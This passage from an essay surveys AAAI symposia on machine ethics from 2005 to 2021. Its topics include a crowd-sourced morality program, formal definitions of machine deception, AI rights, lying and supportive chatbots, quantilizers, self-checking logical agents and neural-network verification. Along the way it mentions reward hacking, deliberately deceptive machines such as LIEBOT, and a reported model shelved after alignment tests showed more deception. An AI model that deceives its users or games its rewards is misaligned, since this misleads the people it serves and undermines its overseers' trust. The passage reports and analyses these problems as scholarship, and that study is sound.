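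His argument about design was stronger. He blamed the scary scenarios on a picture of AI as a logic machine with an explicit goal statement, and noted that nobody had built such a system with human-level intelligence. People, the existing examples of general intelligence, were what he called "swarm relaxation" systems. In such a system, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and motives take account of a great deal of context. Today's neural networks are much closer to this than to the logic machine. Developers have also connected a model's understanding to its motives. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then learns from the results. But people had to build that connection, and neural networks that learn from rewards can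 still find ways to earn them without doing what their developers intended.

### Borrowing the crowd's experience

In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed a robot that follows majority opinion on the web. *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (Rzepka and Araki, 2014) describes a program that uses text from the Japanese web to judge whether an act is moral. The user enters a short phrase such as "to poison a dog", and the program finds sentences that contain it. It then searches the sentences that follow for emotional consequences, such as joy or fear, and social ones, such as praise or punishment. It uses these to score the act from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). The design has no protected set of emotions and no single goal to maximise.

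The program's answers matched people's survey answers in 77.8% of cases. Rzepka and Araki attributed most of the failures to missing context. A search for consequences can establish that "killing time" is harmless, but "Baby is sleeping!" is harder to interpret, because a robot vacuum cleaner has to work out that it is making the noise and should stop.

A program like this would probably reject the dopamine drip, since few people write about forced drugging with approval. Still, judged only against survey answers, it was wrong on more than one simple phrase in five. Rzepka and Araki recognised that crowds can be mistaken and that cultures differ, and they planned to check popular opinion against trustworthy sources such as highly cited research. They also asked, but could not settle, whether a machine that can lie is safe. Most people would want it to mislead a murderer who asks where someone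 is hiding, but the same ability would let it lie to the police for a criminal owner.

### Machines that deceive

The 2015 symposium, Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines, was about this ability. According to *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (Ahmed, Bello and colleagues, 2016), participants seemed unanimous that at least some forms of deception are permissible, and even desirable, in adversarial settings such as war and espionage. They also agreed that machines that can counter deception are valuable. It was less clear what is permissible in friendlier settings, and the organisers left the question of whether a robot may feign emotion to influence people, for instance in therapy, for a future meeting. At the parallel symposium on machine self-confidence, participants asked whether a machine should ever mislead its users about what it can do.

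Building or catching a deceptive machine requires a definition of deception precise enough to program. The papers in AAAI's *Deceptive and Counter-Deceptive Machines* approached this through subjects including fraud detection and the television series *Breaking Bad*. In *A Formal Account of Deception*, the computer scientist Chiaki Sakama used a logic of belief to separate deception by lying, by bluffing and by telling the truth, according to what the speaker believes about the statement. Suppose a used car has been in a crash and the seller wants the buyer to think it hasn't. In the table, p stands for the seller's statement and B(p) means that the seller believes it.

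| Deception by | Seller's belief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | B(not p) | The seller knows about the crash and says there never was one. |
| Bluffing | Neither B(p) nor B(not p) | The seller has no idea and says there never was one. |
| Telling the truth | B(p) | The seller knows about the crash and says, truthfully, that an elderly aunt drove the car only to the shops. |

The buyer ends up with the same false belief each time. A safeguard that compares a machine's statements with its beliefs would catch the lie and the bluff, but not the remark about the aunt. To catch that, it would also need to predict what the listener will conclude.

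The closing panel debated whether a machine can deceive. The US Department of Defense had recently updated its manual on the law of war, which treats autonomous systems as weapons that cannot have obligations. If deception requires violating a norm, and machines are not bound by norms, then only people can deceive. Ahmed and colleagues report that the debate was lively but reached no verdict. They attribute much of the disagreement to differing outlooks; AI researchers try to build agents that approach human autonomy, while most lawyers and policy makers apparently see those agents as tools.

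The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful. Sakama's distinctions refer to beliefs and statements, and a machine could meet them without having any obligations. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the participants' agreement about war. If deception always violates a norm, a general who misleads the enemy by permitted means either violates a norm or isn't deceiving anyone. One could say that the general overrides a standing duty of honesty, as in Ross's theory of duties, but then "violation" includes acts that are entirely right. A person who is misled needs protection whether or not the word "deceive" applies.

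The symposium was mostly about machines designed to deceive or to detect deception. Deception has since become a problem in models that nobody built for it. Reuters reported in September 2026 ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports") that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests and, according to The Wall Street Journal, showed more deception.

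### Should anyone build a machine that matters morally?

The panel had asked whether machines can be moral agents, meaning beings that can be held responsible for what they do. The 2016 symposium, Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents, also covered moral patients, the beings to which others owe moral consideration. Joanna Bryson argued in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016) that people should not build machines of either kind.

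Bryson argues that because people design both their machines and their ethical systems, a robot's moral status is something they decide rather than discover. She understands ethics as the behaviour that keeps a society going, and asks what a society would gain from machines with a moral claim on it. She sees mainly drawbacks. People would have to weigh a product's interests against those of other people, and companies could blame their machines for harm the companies had caused. Designers can avoid these problems, for example by backing up a robot's memory so that nobody has to choose between saving the robot and saving a person from a fire. She accepts that machines which deserve moral consideration are possible, but concludes that we have a duty not to make them.

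The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had defended the other side in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that if one being deserves less consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why. They hold that an AI could exist with no relevant differences from a human being, and that it would deserve similar consideration. Being made of silicon or having been designed wouldn't count as a relevant difference. They think the AI's makers would, if anything, owe it more than they owe a human stranger, somewhat as parents have special duties to their children.

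Bryson's position is partly compatible with Schwitzgebel and Garza's, since hers is about what to build and theirs is about what we would owe to the result. They disagree about whether a society may decide for itself what it owes such machines. Societies have often survived while denying moral standing to some of their people, so the fact that an ethical system keeps a society going is weak evidence that it grants standing to the right beings. But Bryson's advice to avoid building machines with strong claims on us does not depend on her theory of ethics. Someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel and Garza could still follow it, just as people may decide against having children they can't look after. The advice is hard to apply, though, because designers must know which machines would have such claims. It also counts against Waser's plan, which deliberately gives a machine a self and something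 like guilt, and treats what a self is made of as morally irrelevant.

### A decision tree and an apology

Oliver Bendel, a Swiss machine ethicist, avoided most of these difficulties by keeping his machines simple. *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016) starts from a decision tree, a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bendel adds notes giving the moral reasons for the questions. His main example is a self-driving car designed to be considerate towards animals as well as people. In a simplified tree, the first question might be whether there is an animal on the road, and the next whether another car is following closely. The car brakes if the road behind is clear. Otherwise it brakes only as hard as is safe, with a note that the risk to the people behind comes first.

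Anyone who disagrees with the car's behaviour can find the question in the tree that led to it and dispute the note beside that question. Such a tree also has no score to maximise, so reward hacking does not arise. It may be enough for a car that meets a hedgehog, but the car can deal only with situations in the tree. By Susan Anderson's standard it hardly counts as machine ethics, because the designer has done all the ethical thinking.

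Tom Lenaerts and colleagues (2016) studied how moral behaviour could arise among machines that interact repeatedly. *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness in Populations of Autonomous Agents* draws on their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting while the other cooperates. Before playing many rounds together, a pair could agree to cooperate, at a small cost, and a player who broke the agreement owed compensation. Players sometimes defected by accident. Higher-earning strategies spread through the population.

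When players could not apologise, the strategies that spread were vengeful ones, in which a player defected for the remaining rounds once an agreement had failed. When a player who had defected could pay to apologise and the partner could forgive, agreements survived even frequent mistakes and cooperation increased, provided that the apology cost enough.

The number of points a player gives up to apologise matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2. If an apology deducts 0.5 points, a cheat can defect and apologise every time for 1.5 points a round, which is more than honest cooperation earns. If it deducts 1.5, the cheat gets only 0.5. A player who defected by accident with ten rounds left would still give up 1.5 points to apologise, because continued cooperation is worth 10 points.

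The simulated players feel no remorse, and their "apology" is only a payment, so the result is weak evidence on whether a machine can be a moral agent. It is more useful as a warning to designers that if neither a program nor its owner loses anything when the program apologises, the apology gives the other party no reason to expect better behaviour next time.

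## From AI and society to putting ethics into practice, 2018 to 2021

By 2018 the symposia were no longer the obvious place to discuss ethics at AAAI. The subject had gone from having a one-day workshop to having a yearly conference in three years, and two of the later symposia addressed much narrower questions.

### From a workshop to a conference

AAAI's main conference first included a workshop on AI ethics in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists the programme of the second workshop, which ranged from teaching robots human values through stories to reasons why runaway machine intelligence may never happen. At that workshop, a month before the 2016 symposium, Joanna Bryson argued against building moral patients. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, edited the third workshop's papers, *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers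 from the 2017 AAAI Workshop* (2017).

Some of the more technical work on safe motives went to these workshops instead of the symposia. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, of MIRI, presented "quantilizers" as a safer alternative to maximisers. A maximiser picks the action with the highest score, so it will exploit any flaw in the score, like Dewey's cleaning robot that tips out dust to collect it again. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

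Suppose a person asked to clean a room is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the highest-scoring one is the dust trick. A maximiser would choose the trick every time. A quantilizer with q set at 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it would have a 1% chance of choosing the trick. In general, a quantilizer can make a bad action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which plan is bad. But the guarantee depends on how safe the starting range of plans is, and small risks add up. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one dust trick is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

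AAAI then joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) to set up a separate conference. AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018) gives the programme for the conference, held in New Orleans that February. The sponsors included IBM, DeepMind's ethics group and PricewaterhouseCoopers. Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT gave an invited talk on the Moral Machine, an online game that had collected 40 million decisions about self-driving car dilemmas from 3 million people. The conference sold out with more than 300 people registered, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

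Because of its size, the New Orleans conference ran differently from a symposium. Each speaker had ten minutes, including questions, and then joined the session's other speakers for a 20-minute panel. The conference's four areas were AI itself, jobs, law and philosophy. Jobs had an invited talk but no session of papers, so the programme included the question Hibbard had raised in 2005 about mass unemployment, but little research on it.

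### The 2018 symposium

The symposium AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents met at Stanford seven weeks later. Walsh organised it with Francesca Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, and Brent Venable, of Tulane University. All three had also worked on the conference, and both programmes included a paper by Rossi, Venable and two colleagues on preferences and ethical principles. In its call for papers, AAAI asked for a scientific approach that would put the many opinions about AI in perspective. The topics included value alignment, military agents and technological unemployment.

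The sixteen papers in dblp's *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018* (2018) share little beyond the theme. One is about "provably moral" agents that learn from the bottom up, another about a military system with ethical rules, and a third about automated essay scoring. Mark Waser returned with a design for a "conscious moral mind" driven by emotions, and Rzepka and Araki wrote on contextual knowledge, which their 2014 program had lacked. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (2018), Kyle Dent argued that people trust technology whose limits they don't understand, so researchers have a duty to consider the harm their work might do.

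### An agent that checks itself

A machine that keeps learning may no longer behave like the one that passed certification, a problem familiar from the trust symposia. In *Trustworthiness and Safety for Intelligent Ethical Logical Agents via Interval Temporal Logic*, Stefania Costantini and three colleagues at the University of L'Aquila proposed that the agent should keep checking itself while it runs, so that it would avoid unexpected harmful behaviour and keep pursuing its most important goals even when something malfunctions (Costantini, De Gasperis et al., 2018).

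The method is for logical agents, programs whose knowledge and rules take the form of logical statements. Interval temporal logic adds statements about what happens during a given stretch of time. A programmer can use it to write rules that state a condition and a period, and to specify what the agent should do if the condition fails. The agent tests the rules at a frequency that the programmer chooses, and can give some rules priority over others. An invented care robot might have these three:

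| Kind of rule | Period | Condition | If the rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually | 8:00 to 9:00 | The patient has taken the morning pill | Call a nurse |
| Always | All day | The battery is above 20% | Drop minor tasks and recharge |
| Never | All day | The robot gives a second dose within 12 hours | Lock the dispenser and call a nurse |

If the robot tests its rules every ten minutes, the first two work well. A nurse hears about the missed pill by 9:10 at the latest, and a low battery does little damage in ten minutes. But by the time the robot detects that it has broken the third rule, the patient may have swallowed the second dose. The programmer would have to make the robot test this rule before dispensing each pill, and so would have to know beforehand which mistakes are irreversible.

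In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, a later paper on the method, Costantini (2024) still regards certification before use as helpful, but argues that it is insufficient for agents whose beliefs change and for open systems that other agents can join or leave at any time. That seems right, since no certifier can test an agent alongside partners that don't exist yet. But the self-checks catch only the failures that somebody thought to write down. They also depend on what the agent believes, so a robot that wrongly records a pill as taken will pass its own check.

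### From GOODBOT to BESTBOT

Oliver Bendel, whose annotated decision trees had featured in 2016, described a series of chatbots in "From GOODBOT to BESTBOT". The series began in 2012, when a student working for him typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into several chatbots. Most responded inappropriately, according to Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT*. Bendel's team built GOODBOT the following year to respond better. It recognised problems from the user's words and had three levels of response. It first asked questions, tried to calm the user and offered help, and at the highest level it gave an emergency phone number.

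GOODBOT followed seven general rules, one of which was not to lie (Bendel 2018). About three years later the team built LIEBOT, which lied systematically. Bendel (2017) lists seven strategies it used to alter true statements with the help of a dictionary database and search engines. LIEBOT's animated avatar helped users spot the lies. The experiment illustrates that a machine able to recognise a true statement has most of what it needs to produce a false one.

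BESTBOT combined GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's technology and added a camera. *The Bestbot Project* (Studer, 2018) describes the student thesis for which Studer built it. BESTBOT kept the seven rules with small changes and added five more. It estimated the user's emotions from both the face and the text. When the two disagreed, for instance when a user typed "I'm fine" but looked miserable, BESTBOT raised the matter with the user. Studer thought it important that the user confirm the system's conclusions.

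Studer considered faces a better guide to emotion than text, because people are more honest with their expressions. This is doubtful, since Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists reviewed the evidence in 2019 and concluded that people express the same emotion in many different ways, and that one expression can go with several emotions. Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because most users are not in distress. If 10 users in 1,000 are in distress, a detector that recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 9 people who need help and 99 who don't.

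With those numbers, asking the user first is clearly right. A mistaken question does little harm, and the 9 people get some attention. The same numbers are a strong reason not to connect such a chatbot to an automatic police call, a step Bendel discussed as early as 2013. He saw many risks in it, and Robophilosophy's later assessment is that offering support and an emergency number still seems to work.

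The camera creates a different problem, because a person in distress has to let a machine study their face to get the extra help. Bendel and his co-authors later called BESTBOT "a moral machine with some immoral implications", mainly because of privacy. His second paper at the 2018 symposium covered the return of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. BESTBOT was supposed to read passing emotions, a more modest aim, but someone could use the same camera and software to try to judge character.

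### Proving things about a neural network

A neural network's behaviour comes from a large amount of arithmetic, so nobody can inspect its rules as they can inspect GOODBOT's. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello wanted proofs that a robot's actions were permissible, and in 2014 Omohundro wanted to start from provably safe systems. One 2018 symposium included a paper on validating and verifying machine learning for automated vehicles. The March 2019 symposium Verification of Neural Networks was entirely about proofs for learned systems.

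To verify a network is to prove that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot do this, because even a million successful tests leave gaps between the tested inputs. A very small network is enough to show how a proof works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the following steps:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

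The function max(0, ...) replaces negative numbers with zero, and many real networks use it. Suppose y is the speed of a motor that must never run backwards, so we want to prove that y is never negative.

The quickest method is to bound each step separately. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The smallest h1 minus the largest h2 is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest h1 minus the smallest h2 is 2 − 0 = 2. This method therefore gives bounds of −1 and 2 for y, which don't prove the condition.

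In fact y can never be −1. That would require h1 to be 0, which happens only when both inputs are 0, and h2 to be 1, which happens only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The method treats h1 and h2 separately, so it doesn't account for their dependence on the same inputs.

The remedy is to split the problem into two cases at the point where h2 changes its behaviour:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is never negative.
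- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is never negative either.

These cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Splitting works because within each case the network is a sum of multiples of its inputs, so the verifier can cancel terms before it looks for the smallest value. The first step needed no split because x1 + x2 cannot be negative here.

Each unit that could be in either of two states doubles the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give over a billion. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units, which would give about 2 × 10^90 cases if all of them needed splitting. Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases by finding tighter bounds that settle many at once, and they split only where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case,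 though, no known method avoids the exponential growth.

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. By 2022 its tasks included VGG-16, a standard image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Verifiers had to prove that small changes to an image's pixels could not alter the label. This is a large advance on verifying 300 units, but the proofs cover only tiny ranges of input, and the largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16.

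Besides size, another obstacle is that some requirements are hard to specify. "The motor never runs backwards" is easy to write as a condition on y, but nobody knows how to write "the system never deceives its user" as a condition on a network's output, because even a true statement can deceive, as it did in Sakama's example of the used-car seller.

### Could a machine be conscious?

The 2005 organisers had set consciousness aside, and the 2014 call had discouraged arguments about it, but a 2019 symposium, Towards Conscious AI Systems, was devoted to it. Its organisers included Antonio Chella, of the University of Palermo, and David Gamez, of Middlesex University. The basic disagreement in the field is about what consciousness depends on. Functionalists hold that it depends on how a system processes information, so a computer organised in the right way would be conscious whatever it was made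 of. Their opponents hold that it depends on the physical or biological processes in a brain, so a program could copy everything a brain computes without feeling anything.

Whether a machine can feel matters for Bryson's dispute with Schwitzgebel and Garza about what people would owe to machines, since many philosophers think a being has moral claims only if it can feel. Researchers now often assess AI systems against a list of features drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness, as Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did in 2023. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes functionalism, so it cannot persuade anyone who rejects that view.

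### Implementing AI Ethics, 2021

The symposium Implementing AI Ethics took place online in spring 2021, during the pandemic. More than 70 people took part, above AAAI's usual target. Marija Slavkovik, an AI researcher at the University of Bergen, described it in AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021). Over three days, participants discussed machine ethics, values and policy. Some sessions ran twice, once for American time zones and once for European ones, so many participants rarely met each other.

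Slavkovik began her account with the 2005 symposium, the one event she wished she could have attended. Since then, AI ethics had grown into a larger field around machine ethics, with two directions. One is to make machines behave in line with the values of users and society, which is close to the 2005 programme. The other is to keep AI research and its applications under adequate human oversight, and it includes work on accountability, fairness and privacy. Much of the second would have counted as computer ethics in 2005. Slavkovik did not consider the 2021 meeting a direct descendant of the 2005 symposium, but she expected good ideas from it as well because of the mix of people and the form of the discussions.

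Bryson opened the meeting by arguing that words such as trust and responsibility apply only to humans, not to machines. When people believe the sell-by date on a milk carton, they trust a system of certification, consumer protection and quality control, not the carton itself. If the milk is sour, they complain to the shop or the dairy.

On this view, much of the research at the trust symposia used the wrong word, though the researchers could write "reliance" instead and their findings would stand. An evacuee still has to decide whether to follow a particular robot down a corridor. Bryson's point has more force when something has gone wrong. Someone who says that a machine betrayed their trust is blaming something that cannot pay compensation or change its ways, which draws blame away from the company that sold it. This was one of her reasons in 2016 for opposing machines with moral standing.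 However, trust in institutions can be badly calibrated too, as it was with the regulators who certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

Participants ended with three agendas, for companies, policy and research. The corporate agenda addressed the gap between agreeing on guidelines and acting on them at every level of an organisation, including when it buys AI from someone else. A bank may promise to lend fairly, for instance, without telling the employee who buys its credit-scoring software which test of fairness the product must pass. Participants also noted that companies need worldwide guidelines, although no authority can enforce them everywhere. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had already presented a "proposal for a global solution" to AI regulation at the New Orleans conference.

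The policy agenda was mostly about standards and certification. Participants asked how to identify undesirable behaviour in software, who can do it, and what support they need to act on what they find. They also found that they lacked agreed terms. "Transparency" could mean a property of an algorithm, a value people want in society, or how much information about a system regulators can inspect. A company could meet the last definition by giving an inspector thousands of pages of documents, while its customers still had no idea why it had turned them down.

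The main difficulty in the research agenda was measurement. People manage most moral choices with common sense, but a machine needs someone to formalise and measure the features of each option and the trade-offs between them. The Andersons had faced this problem in 2005 with JEREMY, which relied on its user to supply the numbers. In 2021, Slavkovik still listed this kind of measurement among the things researchers did not know how to do.
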